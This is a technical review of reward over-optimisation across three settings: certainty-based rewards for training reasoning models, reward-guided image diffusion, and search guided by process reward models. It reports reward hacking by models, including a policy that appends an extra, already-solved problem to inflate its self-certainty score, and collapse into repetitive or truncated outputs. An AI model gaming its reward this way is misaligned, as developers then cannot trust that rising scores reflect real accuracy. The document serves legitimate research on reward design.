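Known answers and test programs for checking a model's work are expensive to produce, and many tasks have neither. Some researchers therefore reward the model for its own certainty, which they can compute from its next-token probabilities alone. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence.

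Training on certainty changes the model, unlike searching for low-entropy text, as in the experiments with masked diffusion models. The changed model then usually computes the next round of scores.

### Two certainty scores

Let $p_t$ be the model's distribution over the next token at position $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens. The negative-entropy reward is

$$r_{\text{ent}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

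Self-certainty is the average KL divergence from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary the same probability:

$$r_{\text{sc}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} \ln\big(V\, p_t(v)\big)$$

In the earlier example with three candidate tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts entropy from 0.71 to 0.38 nats and raises self-certainty from 0.58 to 1.70. Self-certainty grows without limit as the unlikely tokens become even less likely, while negative entropy cannot rise above zero.

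Most of these experiments use GRPO. If four responses to the same prompt have self-certainties of 20, 22, 24 and 26, the update makes the last two more likely and the first two less likely, regardless of which are correct. This helps only if responses with higher self-certainty tend to be correct.

### Early gains

In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the negative-entropy reward to train six instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Every model improved on all five benchmarks. As a control, they also trained the models with a reward for putting the answer in the right format. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

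| Benchmark | Before training | Format reward | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.6 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| MATH500 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 82.3 |
| AMC (contest mathematics) | 42.3 | 45.8 | 51.8 |
| AIME 2024 (harder contest) | 11.0 | 15.6 | 27.0 |
| GPQA (doctoral-level science) | 31.1 | 33.8 | 36.5 |

On every benchmark except GSM8K, each model was trained and tested on the same problems, though the training didn't use the answers. On GSM8K, which has separate training problems, the format reward did slightly better than negative entropy for three of the six models. The larger gains may therefore depend partly on training on the test problems.

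Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, instead used self-certainty as the reward to train Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 67.3% to 79.2% on GSM8K and from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH500. A reward for correct answers did a little better, at 82.6% and 63.6%. On LiveCodeBench's programming problems, self-certainty raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the correctness reward lowered it to 8.5%.

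Negative entropy was less stable than self-certainty in their tests. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B already wrote repetitive text, and after a few updates with negative entropy it produced the same single character whatever the prompt. The 3-billion-parameter model reached about the same peak with either reward, but then declined steadily under negative entropy and kept its gains under self-certainty.

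Self-certainty also failed when a frozen copy of the original model did the scoring. After about 100 updates, the policy learned to append an extra, already-solved problem to its answers, which raised its score while accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current model prevented this, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that a reward that changes with the policy resists exploitation. But their main run on this model lasted only 58 updates, fewer than the policy took to learn the exploit under the frozen scorer.

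*No Free Lunch* (2025) reports a decline even with current scores. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained several Qwen base models, which had not learned to follow instructions, on three certainty rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then fell, eventually below its starting level, although a model specialised in mathematics kept improving. Most of the early gain came from better instruction-following, not better reasoning. Models that could already follow instructions gained little.

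### A study of programming

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared certainty with correctness on 6,753 programming problems. Their main model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They tried self-certainty, negative entropy, the average log-probability of the chosen tokens, and the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. The control run used GRPO with test programs.

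| Measure | Certainty rewards, step 10 | Certainty rewards, step 100 | Correctness reward, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | About 7,300 | 731–1,049 | About 5,300 |
| Trajectory entropy | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6–36.2 | 24.5 |
| Reasoning-related tokens | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

Trajectory entropy here is the average surprisal of the tokens the model chose. Its fall from 1.05 nats to between 0.10 and 0.21 nats means that the typical probability of a chosen token rose from about 35% to between 81% and 90%.

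Accuracy on LiveCodeBench again rose and then fell. With negative entropy as the reward, it peaked at 16.6% at step 30, above the 15.4% that the correctness reward reached at step 100, but dropped to 13.9% by step 160. With self-certainty, it peaked at about 15% and fell to 9.3% by step 200, the worst result of the four in these runs, although Zhao and colleagues had found self-certainty the more robust reward.

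The model trained on the probability gap also got worse at mathematics. Between steps 80 and 105, the share of AIME 2024 problems it solved in at least one of 32 attempts fell from 76.7% to 60.0%. Its certainty rose for both correct and incorrect programs, so certainty distinguished between them less well than it did in the model trained on correctness.

Training could also fail by making responses very long. By steps 150 to 170, models trained on the three rewards other than self-certainty were writing responses of 8,000 tokens or more, close to the limit of 8,192, with almost no entropy. With fewer samples per problem, the same rewards led to short responses instead.

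A control with random rewards gives further reason to doubt that certainty is a useful reward. When Jin and colleagues allowed responses of up to 16,000 tokens in training, the model scored 18.5% on LiveCodeBench with the correctness reward, 15.2% with random rewards, and 14.5% with the best certainty reward.

Qwen3-4B was an exception. It reached 41.5% when trained with self-certainty as the reward, compared with 34.6% with the correctness reward, and the lead lasted until the run ended at step 105. On a newer set of problems, the two rewards gave about equal results. Jin and colleagues attribute the result to the model's greater capacity, but size alone cannot explain it, because a 7-billion-parameter coding model collapsed much as the smallest model did.

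### How bad answers satisfy the score

Suppose a response contains 900 tokens of reasoning with an average entropy of 0.5 nats, followed by 100 tokens of code at 0.1 nats. The whole response averages 0.46 nats. If the model is equally sure of the code without the reasoning, removing the reasoning lowers the average to 0.1. Keeping the reasoning and adding 4,000 tokens of a repeated phrase, at 0.01 nats each, also lowers it to 0.1, so a score based on average entropy is the same for both responses.

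Reasoning lowers such a score because the model is often uncertain at connecting words, which surest-first decoding also postpones. Zhang and colleagues found that words such as "but", "wait" and "because" became rarer as training continued.

The formula used for the reward influences which fault appears. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five rewards on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Rewarding the total probability of a response made responses very short, as searching for the most probable translation did. Rewards based on average entropy led to repetition. The model deteriorated more slowly when it was rewarded for self-certainty or for agreeing with the majority of its own answers.

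The majority reward can make a model certain of a mistake without any change in length. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time, and other answers the rest of the time. The wrong answer wins the vote and earns a reward of 1, while all other answers earn 0. Training to the optimum multiplies the wrong answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, according to the odds formula for the tilted distribution. With $\beta$ at 1, its share rises to 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three, by which point the right answer's share has fallen to 3.5%.

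He et al. prove that this process converges on the initial majority answer if that answer remains the majority and every update increases its share. If that answer is correct, accuracy rises to 100%.

### When confidence is a good guide

Certainty training works best when the model already gives good answers fairly often and is more confident in them than in bad ones. Zhao et al. could not raise the near-zero accuracy of a Llama base model, probably because it had not learned the chat format. In a separate study, He et al. trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

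Certainty on the training problems matters less than these results suggest. He and colleagues also trained on 32 problems whose majority answer was almost always wrong, and accuracy on separate contest problems still improved. They argue that sharpening carries over to other problems where the model's confidence is a better guide to the correct answer. Better formatting could also account for some of the gain, given what Zhang and colleagues found.

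Collapse depended on the number of training problems. In runs of 600 updates with the majority reward, training on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse, while training on 512 or more always did. With 32 problems, the policy ended only 0.057 nats from the reference model, about half as far as with 512. This may help explain why Prabhudesai and colleagues saw gains in instruction-tuned models where Zhang and colleagues saw little, since the former trained on two contest benchmarks with only 30 and 83 problems. However, Jin and colleagues still saw collapse, though later, when they trained on a small set of 279 programming problems.

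### Stopping in time

Tuning the training settings mostly delays the decline rather than preventing it. He et al. combined their most stable settings, but training still collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through 17,000 problems. In Jin et al.'s runs, a KL penalty slowed the loss of entropy but did not stop it.

A developer cannot tell from the reward alone that accuracy is falling. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports two runs in which self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell to zero. The most direct safeguard is to test the model regularly on a small set of problems with known answers and keep the best version. Without known answers, a developer can watch for sudden changes in length, entropy or repetition, but these do not show exactly when accuracy peaks.

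He et al. use the collapse to test the starting model. They record the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the true answers. Across seven models, this step ranged from 14 to 195, and models that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. They describe the test as needing no correct answers, although measuring the agreement does require them.

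Another option is to switch to a correctness reward before the collapse. Jin and colleagues did this after 50 steps of self-certainty training, and the model reached 15.1% on LiveCodeBench, about the same as with the correctness reward from the start. Switching after 105 steps gave only 12.0%. With negative entropy, the late switch did much less harm, giving 14.8% compared with 15.1%. In mathematics, Zhao and colleagues got 67.2% on MATH500 from one pass with self-certainty followed by one with correct answers, compared with 64.4% from two passes with correct answers.

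Lu and colleagues instead changed the reward. They had found that rewarding only the most certain tenth of tokens gave fast gains followed by a steep decline, while rewarding only the least certain tenth preserved more of the improvement. Their method sorts each response's tokens by self-certainty and averages the scores within several windows, from the most certain tokens to the least. One response beats another if it has the higher average in enough windows. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise. Responses too short to fill the windows are excluded from the update, which removes one incentive to shorten the reasoning.

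Across 12 benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 24.0% to 39.2% at the end of training, compared with 34.5% for the best version trained on plain self-certainty. For Qwen3-1.7B the average rose from 39.2% to 45.3%, but the version that did best on held-out problems had reached 46.6%, so the method may reduce the decline without eliminating it.

### Choosing steps without training

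Researchers can also use a model's certainty to choose among reasoning steps without changing its weights. Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, sampled two, four or eight versions of each step and kept the one with the highest average self-certainty. They tested five instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The method consistently beat greedy decoding on MATH500, even with two candidates, and in several cases matched or beat a majority vote with a similar number of samples. It also helped on school mathematics problems in Danish, where one model's accuracy was up to four times as high as with greedy decoding.

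Selection does not change the model, so it cannot inflate the model's certainty from one prompt to the next. In ordinary greedy runs, correct solutions had higher self-certainty than incorrect ones from the earliest steps, which gave the method a useful signal.

With 16 candidates per step, Legrand and colleagues found that selecting at every step still lowered accuracy, which was highest when they selected only within the first one to five steps. By the best-of-n formula, each choice among 16 adds at most 1.8 nats of KL divergence, so three steps add at most 5.5 nats, while the maximum of forty could add 73. They suggest that over-optimisation caused the decline, but they tested this on one model and only 100 problems, so small differences between the settings could be due to chance.

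## Do image generators show the same pattern?

Retraining an image generator heavily to raise a single score makes its pictures worse and more alike, much as it does with text. The evidence is more mixed for methods that leave the generator unchanged and search for starting noise that produces high-scoring pictures. Some of these searches end in blank pictures, but two methods from 2026 raised the score with little measured loss of variety.

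### Noise, pictures and rewards

Most of this research uses diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. To train one, developers mix a real picture $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon$$

As $t$ rises from 0 to 1, noise gradually replaces the picture. The network learns to reverse this process. To make a new picture, a program starts with pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by a prompt. Some programs add fresh noise at each step. Others add none, so the prompt and starting noise fully determine the picture. Some newer models need only one step.

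Several kinds of score serve as rewards. Aesthetic Score predicts how attractive people would find a picture. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward predict which picture people would prefer for a given prompt. CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt by turning both into vectors and computing their cosine similarity. Other rewards use rules to check one property, such as whether the lettering is correct or whether the picture has the right number of objects.

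Developers can apply a reward by retraining the network, usually with a version of GRPO that treats each denoising step as an action and rewards the finished picture. They can also leave the network unchanged and search for noise that leads to high-scoring pictures.

### Searches that end in blank pictures

In *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, Ramesh and Mardani (2025) looked for noise that made pictures brighter or their files smaller. At each denoising step, their program starts with a random noise vector and tries four alternatives, some drawn afresh and others close to the current vector. The generator predicts the finished picture from each alternative, and the program keeps the one with the best-scoring prediction. It repeats this 20 times per step. The setting $\lambda$ controls how far the nearby alternatives can be from the current vector.

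When $\lambda$ was too high, the search sometimes returned completely white pictures for the brightness reward and single-colour pictures for the file-size reward. These pictures score well because white is the maximum brightness and a single colour takes very little space to store. The rewards measured brightness and file size correctly, but they didn't measure anything else a user would want.

Ramesh and Mardani point out that this happened only with rewards that ignore the prompt, and that lowering $\lambda$ prevents it. But the brightness scores were extreme even at the setting they chose. With a small generator that makes 64-by-64-pixel pictures, average brightness rose from 0.497 to 0.981, where 1 is pure white. Best-of-4 reached only 0.577. If a subject has a brightness of 0.5 and everything around it is white, an average of 0.981 means the subject covers less than 4% of the picture.

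On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, brightness rose only from 0.480 to 0.711. The same few ways of raising the score appeared across prompts. Brighter pictures often had a smaller or partly hidden subject, and pictures with smaller files were often blurred or looked like cartoons.

A search that strays from ordinary noise is risky because it gives the network inputs unlike any in its training. In FLUX, a widely used open model, the starting noise is a vector of 65,536 random numbers. Its length, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers, is almost always between 253 and 259. The most probable vector is all zeros, with a length of 0, but like the run of all heads in the coin example, it never comes up in practice.

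Ramesh and Mardani also argue that their search avoids mode collapse because it does not change the model. But they did not measure variety across sets of pictures, and selection can remove variety without changing a model, as it did in the sky example.

### Retraining on a preference score

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how retraining affects variety. They call it "preference mode collapse" when a model settles on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures, such as those with one dominant style or constant overexposure. They retrained FLUX to maximise HPS-v2.1, a preference score, using two versions of GRPO for 300 steps each.

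To measure the collapse, they built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different faces, art styles, object layouts and lighting. It uses four measures:

- Face similarity is the average cosine similarity between generated faces, so lower is better.
- Style coverage estimates how much of the range of real paintings the generated ones cover.
- Layout variety measures how much the positions of objects differ between pictures made from the same prompt.
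- Tonal variety adds up the spread of brightness, contrast and colour saturation across pictures.

The table also includes D²-Align, their own method, which uses a corrected version of the reward.

| Model | HPS-v2.1 (reward) | Aesthetic Score | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, not retrained | 0.310 | 6.42 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
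| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 6.07 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 5.89 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 6.45 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Both versions of GRPO raised the reward and reduced variety on all four measures. Flow-GRPO had the highest reward and lost three-quarters of its style coverage. It also became worse at following prompts. Its score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects, fell from 0.663 to 0.517. But its ImageReward score rose slightly, from 1.670 to 1.703, so checking a second preference score may not reveal a severe loss of variety.

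Twenty evaluators also noticed the difference when they chose which of five models best showed the requested variety. For lighting, they chose Flow-GRPO 7.7% of the time and the original FLUX 26.7%. For style, the figures were 8.6% and 18.2%.

DivGenBench partly measures how well a generator follows the prompt. If a user asks for a Cubist painting and gets a glossy photograph, the generator has failed to follow the prompt, and the picture is also a sign of low diversity. Only the layout measure compares pictures made from the same prompt, so a generator that returned one fixed picture for each prompt could still do well on the other three measures.

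### When the reward checks only one thing

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how much pictures made from the same prompt vary, using the average distance between them in the feature space of DINOv3, a vision model. They retrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two rule-based rewards, with runs of 600 steps for correct lettering and 2,000 for GenEval. They did not train on PickScore or HPSv3, another preference score.

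| Reward | Training | Reward score | PickScore | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering | None | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Lettering | GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| Lettering | GRPO, KL penalty | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Lettering | GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| GenEval | None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GenEval | GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
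| GenEval | GRPO, KL penalty | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GenEval | GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

Without a penalty, the model learned to write legible signs but surrounded them with noise and blurred backgrounds. A KL penalty prevented most of the damage, and both preference scores ended slightly above their starting levels. With the penalty, the model also learned less of the task, reaching 0.81 on GenEval instead of 0.95.

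The penalty held back learning more in a test of counting. He et al. trained models to draw one to nine objects and then asked them for ten. With a strong KL penalty, accuracy on ten objects was 9%, compared with 28% with no penalty and 38% with GARDO. The original model scored only 1%, and the penalty kept the trained model close to it.

### Penalising only doubtful pictures

GARDO tries to keep the benefits of the KL penalty at a lower cost by applying it only where the reward looks unreliable. It compares the reward's ranking of a picture with the rankings from two other scorers. If $w(x)$ is the share of a batch that picture $x$ beats on the training reward, and $w_1(x)$ and $w_2(x)$ are the shares it beats on the other two, the uncertainty is

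$$U(x) = w(x) - \frac{w_1(x) + w_2(x)}{2}$$

A picture that beats 95% of the batch on lettering but only 30% and 20% on the other two scorers has an uncertainty of 0.70. GARDO penalises only about the most uncertain tenth of pictures for moving away from the original model. This check cannot catch a fault that all three scorers overlook. The two extra scorers are Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, so neither is an independent test of GARDO, although He and colleagues list both among the unseen scores.

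GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy whenever the two have drifted too far apart, or after a fixed number of steps. This stops the penalty from blocking progress, but it also lets optimisation pressure build up. With an ordinary KL penalty, if each round of training reached its optimum before the next reset, $k$ rounds would produce

$$p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{kR(y)/\beta}$$

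after rescaling. That is the same as a single round with a penalty $k$ times weaker. In the earlier example of two poems with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, one round with $\beta = 0.1$ gives odds of 2.7 to 1, while ten rounds give 22,026 to 1. Resetting the reference therefore cannot prevent collapse by itself.

GARDO seems to delay the decline more than prevent it. Between 600 and 1,400 training steps, the lettering score rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and variety fell from 21.6 to 21.0. These losses are still much smaller than those from GRPO without a penalty.

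A simpler change also helped a little. Within each group of pictures, GRPO normally subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, and the change skips the division. If four pictures score 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, dividing makes their differences count as much as if they had scored 0, 1, 2 and 3. Without the division, tiny, possibly meaningless differences stay small. On the lettering task, this raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32 and variety from 18.2 to 19.4.

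### Correcting the reward's taste

Chen and colleagues instead try to remove a bias from the reward. HPS-v2.1 compares the vector for a picture with the vector for its prompt, and it tends to overrate smooth, glossy pictures. They noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy picture. D²-Align replaces such hand-picked words with a learned vector $b$. If $e$ is the prompt's vector, it computes

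$$e_{+} = \frac{e + b}{\lVert e + b \rVert}, \qquad e_{-} = \frac{e - b}{\lVert e - b \rVert}, \qquad \tilde{e} = e_{-} + 1.5\,(e_{+} - e_{-})$$

and scores the picture against $\tilde{e}$ instead of $e$. The first stage of training keeps the generator fixed and chooses $b$ to give its existing pictures high scores, which presumably leaves less to gain from extra gloss. The second stage retrains the generator on the corrected reward.

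D²-Align had the best variety in the table, but it raised the original reward only about 60% as much as Flow-GRPO did. Its generator trained for 20 steps, compared with 300 for the two versions of GRPO, although steps in different algorithms are not directly comparable. Some of its advantage in variety may therefore come from weaker optimisation. Chen and colleagues report that the same correction reduced collapse when they added it to DanceGRPO without changing that method's other settings, which suggests that the correction itself helps.

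Adding a second reward can offset some of the first one's bias. When Flow-GRPO trained on CLIP score as well as HPS-v2.1, its style coverage was 0.133 instead of 0.044 and its tonal variety was 0.316 instead of 0.168, though both were still below the original model's. Mixing rewards can also slow learning, as He and colleagues found when they combined the lettering reward with two learned scores.

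A remedy can look better simply because it optimised the reward less, so it is fairer to compare methods at the same reward. GARDO and GRPO without a penalty can be compared this way because both reached 0.95 on GenEval. GARDO scored 9.27 on HPSv3, compared with 6.73 for GRPO, and 25.0 on variety, compared with 15.6.

### Rewarding variety directly

Because even an unbiased reward can narrow the outputs, some methods make variety part of the goal.

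GARDO does this within each group of pictures for the same prompt. If a picture scores above the group's average, GARDO multiplies its advantage by the distance to its nearest neighbour in the group. If two such pictures have the same score, one at a distance of 0.40 from its nearest neighbour gets eight times the advantage of one at 0.05. Pictures that score below average get no bonus, so the model gains nothing from making strange but bad pictures.

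On GenEval, this bonus raised variety from 20.0 to 25.0, above the original model's 21.8. It also raised the HPSv3 score from 8.61 to 9.27. The variety figure needs some caution because the bonus and the test both measure distance in DINOv3's feature space. Variety is therefore also a proxy that training optimises, and the model could learn differences that change DINOv3's features but do not matter to people. The rise in HPSv3 is more independent evidence that the bonus helped.

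Another approach is to score a whole set of pictures at once. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues attribute the sameness that appears late in GRPO training partly to scoring pictures one at a time, which ignores the overall distribution. *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier method, meant to reduce biases such as those of gender and age, that rewards a set of pictures for covering the same range as a reference set. If the reference set contains equal numbers of men and women, a batch showing only men scores poorly, however good each portrait is. The developer chooses the reference set, and so must decide in advance which kinds of variety matter.

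### Higher rewards without collapse

The strongest counter-evidence comes from a search that adjusts the starting noise while keeping it close to ordinary noise. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (Hwang and Sung, 2026) uses one-step generators, so it takes little compute to find how a small change in the starting noise would alter the reward. The search follows this gradient for 200 steps.

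An unrestricted search can create patterns in the noise that would almost never occur at random, even if the vector keeps its usual length. To prevent this, the method breaks each update into frequencies and divides them into blocks of 16. It then makes the smallest change that gives every block the average strength and spread expected of random noise, and does the same to the noise vector after each update. This stops any single frequency from dominating, so strong patterns cannot build up.

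The table shows results for a one-step version of FLUX with Aesthetic Score as the reward. MPGR is an earlier method that penalises unusual noise instead of correcting it.

| Search | Aesthetic Score (reward) | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.99 | 0.219 | 0.296 | 0.830 |
| Gradient, no safeguard | 7.01 | 0.213 | 0.268 | 0.408 |
| MPGR | 7.13 | 0.220 | 0.292 | 0.754 |
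| Hwang and Sung | 8.91 | 0.220 | 0.299 | 0.855 |

The unrestricted search over-optimised the reward, raising it while lowering every other score. Hwang and Sung raised the reward almost three times as much without lowering the other scores. Their gain was more than four times that of best-of-200, which reached a reward of 6.65, so weak optimisation cannot explain why the other scores didn't fall. Loosening the restriction brought the damage back. With blocks of 32,768 frequencies instead of 16, the reward reached only 7.88 and HPSv2 fell to 0.262.

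The restriction addresses only failures caused by noise that the network has never learned to handle. The generator still occasionally makes bad pictures from ordinary noise, and this search could find one if the reward overrated it.

The evidence on variety is weaker than the evidence on quality. Hwang and Sung generated 1,125 pictures with the search and found an Inception Score of 21.1, compared with 21.6 and 22.3 for two sets made without it. Inception Score is high when a classifier recognises many different kinds of object in a set. If each prompt names a different animal, the score can stay high even when every picture of a given animal is the same. The Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of different pictures, was slightly higher with the search, at 7.0 compared with 6.4 to 6.6 without it. Both scores cover the whole collection, so they do not show how much pictures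 for the same prompt differed.

The distribution of pictures did change. FID, which measures the distance between two sets of pictures, was 14.5 between the two sets made without the search and 26 to 27 between each of those and the optimised set. Hwang and Sung interpret the shift as improvement, but FID alone can't show whether the pictures improved or took on a shared new style.

*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026) tested more directly how much images generated from the same prompt vary. Its method, LeNO, trains a network to make one small correction to the starting noise while the generator stays fixed. The correction depends on the starting noise, so different starting points need not lead to the same picture. A KL term discourages large corrections.

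One experiment used SDXL-Turbo to make eight pictures for each of 100 prompts and compared them in pairs. After 800 training steps, the average differences in appearance and content were 99.2% to 105.5% of those without the correction. This held for all three rewards tested, and two measures of picture quality also improved.

Here, training did not push the reward very hard. On the same prompts, training on Aesthetic Score raised that score only from 6.12 to 6.18. In the main comparison, which used other prompts, LeNO achieved about a third of best-of-800's gain in Aesthetic Score, three-fifths in ImageReward and three-quarters in PickScore. The variety test stopped at 800 steps, while full training lasted 5,000.

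LeNO reached its highest rewards when Kim and colleagues also chose the best of 50 corrected pictures, which raised ImageReward from 0.76 to 1.44. The variety test did not include that combination. Kim and colleagues also tested variety in protein design, where LeNO raised one generator's share of usable structures from 15% to 31%. The average similarity between structures rose slightly, from 0.34 to 0.38.

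## What goes wrong when a score guides every step of a search?

Best-of-n applies the score once, to finished answers. A program can also score partial answers and drop the poor ones early, which saves a lot of work if the scores are reliable. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. Only about one in a million complete samples would then be right. A program that could recognise a correct step would need two tries per step on average, or about 40 single-step tries in total.

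In mathematics, the scorer is usually a process reward model (PRM), a network that scores a solution after each step, typically a paragraph. Developers train it on people's judgements of individual steps or on rollouts. With rollouts, the generator finishes each partial solution several times, and the PRM learns to predict the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer.

A beam search with a budget of 16 might keep four partial solutions, sample four next steps for each, score the 16 results and keep the best four. Greedy search keeps only the best one. Keeping all 16 and sampling one continuation for each would be best-of-16.

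The program never returns to a partial solution it has dropped. If it drops the last one that was heading for the right answer, accurate scores at later steps cannot recover it. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example for beam search that ranks partial solutions by estimated likelihood. In this example, if the right token has a probability of 1% at each step, a search with up to 625 samples per partial solution loses the right answer at least half the time. The example needs far more than 100 million possible tokens, so it fits whole reasoning steps better than single words.

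He and colleagues also prove that ignoring rarely sampled tokens greatly reduces the number of samples needed and lets the search handle long answers much better than best-of-n. But this guarantee assumes that the right partial answer is always more probable than any other of the same length, which is often untrue in practice.

### How a hopeless prefix wins

Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse the same failure for PRMs in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. They call a partial solution, or prefix, viable if some continuation reaches the right answer, and hopeless if none does. They model each PRM score as the prefix's true value plus a fixed bias and random noise. Greedy search fails when a hopeless prefix outscores every viable one.

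Suppose there are $k$ viable and $m$ hopeless candidates, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\Gamma$ be the largest lead that any viable prefix has over any hopeless one before noise. The probability of failure at this step is then at least

$$\Phi(a)^{k}\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(a + \frac{\Gamma}{\sigma}\right)^{m}\right]$$

for any number $a$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The first factor is the chance that noise raises no viable prefix by more than $a$ standard deviations. The second is the chance that noise carries at least one hopeless prefix past all of them anyway. The table uses the value of $a$ that gives the highest minimum.

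| Viable | Hopeless | Lead, in standard deviations of noise | Minimum risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 2 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 60 | 2 | 7.2% |
| 4 | 12 | 1 | 14% |
| 1 | 15 | 2 | 20% |

Compared with the first row, the second adds hopeless candidates, the third doubles the noise, and the fourth has a weaker generator that produced only one viable prefix in 16. The actual risk can be much higher than the minimum. It is about 40% when there is one viable prefix and 15 hopeless ones all trail it by two standard deviations.

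A weak generator may also produce no viable candidate. If each candidate has a 10% chance of being viable, all 16 are hopeless 19% of the time. Joo and Klabjan warn that drawing more candidates also gives hopeless prefixes more chances to win. In this example, though, quadrupling the pool from one viable and 15 hopeless candidates to four and 60 lowers the actual risk of choosing a hopeless one from about 40% to about 20%.

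### Wider beams and longer solutions

A beam of width $w$ fails only if at least $w$ hopeless prefixes outscore every viable one. With one viable and 15 hopeless prefixes, widening the beam from one to four lowers the minimum risk of failure from 20% to 5%.

But the search has to avoid failure at every step. If the risk of failure is 5% per step, the chance of getting through 20 steps is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, so the search fails 64% of the time. At 1% per step, it fails 18% of the time. For the search to succeed nine times in ten, the risk per step has to be no more than about 0.5%. Real risks probably vary from step to step, and Joo and Klabjan assume that PRM scores are noisiest early in the search, when the answer is still far off.

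Their proof also assumes that the noise is normally distributed and independent between candidates, and that the bias has a fixed limit. Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Two prefixes that share a mistaken idea will probably get similar scores, so if the PRM scores that idea too highly, versions of it may fill the whole beam. A wider beam then protects less than the calculation suggests.

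Joo and Klabjan did not measure $\Gamma$ for a real PRM, so the theory explains how search can fail but not how often it does. The division of prefixes into viable and hopeless is also too sharp. Almost every prefix is literally viable, because a model can notice a mistake and correct it. The analysis makes more sense if "hopeless" means "unlikely to recover", and it may apply less to models that check their own work.

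### Does step-by-step search lose to best-of-n?

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), an influential early comparison, tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition mathematics problems. PRM-guided beam search clearly beat best-of-n with small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew to 256 samples, and it often fell behind.

The results depended on problem difficulty, measured by how often the model solved each problem unaided. On the easiest two of five levels, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. On the third and fourth levels, beam search consistently did better than best-of-n. Neither method made much progress on the hardest problems.

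Snell and colleagues attribute the losses to over-optimising the PRM. Some high-scoring solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, while others had only one or two steps. They also tried looking up to three steps ahead before scoring each candidate, which should make the scores more accurate. This generally did worst for a given budget, but the extra steps used budget that the other methods spent on more candidates.

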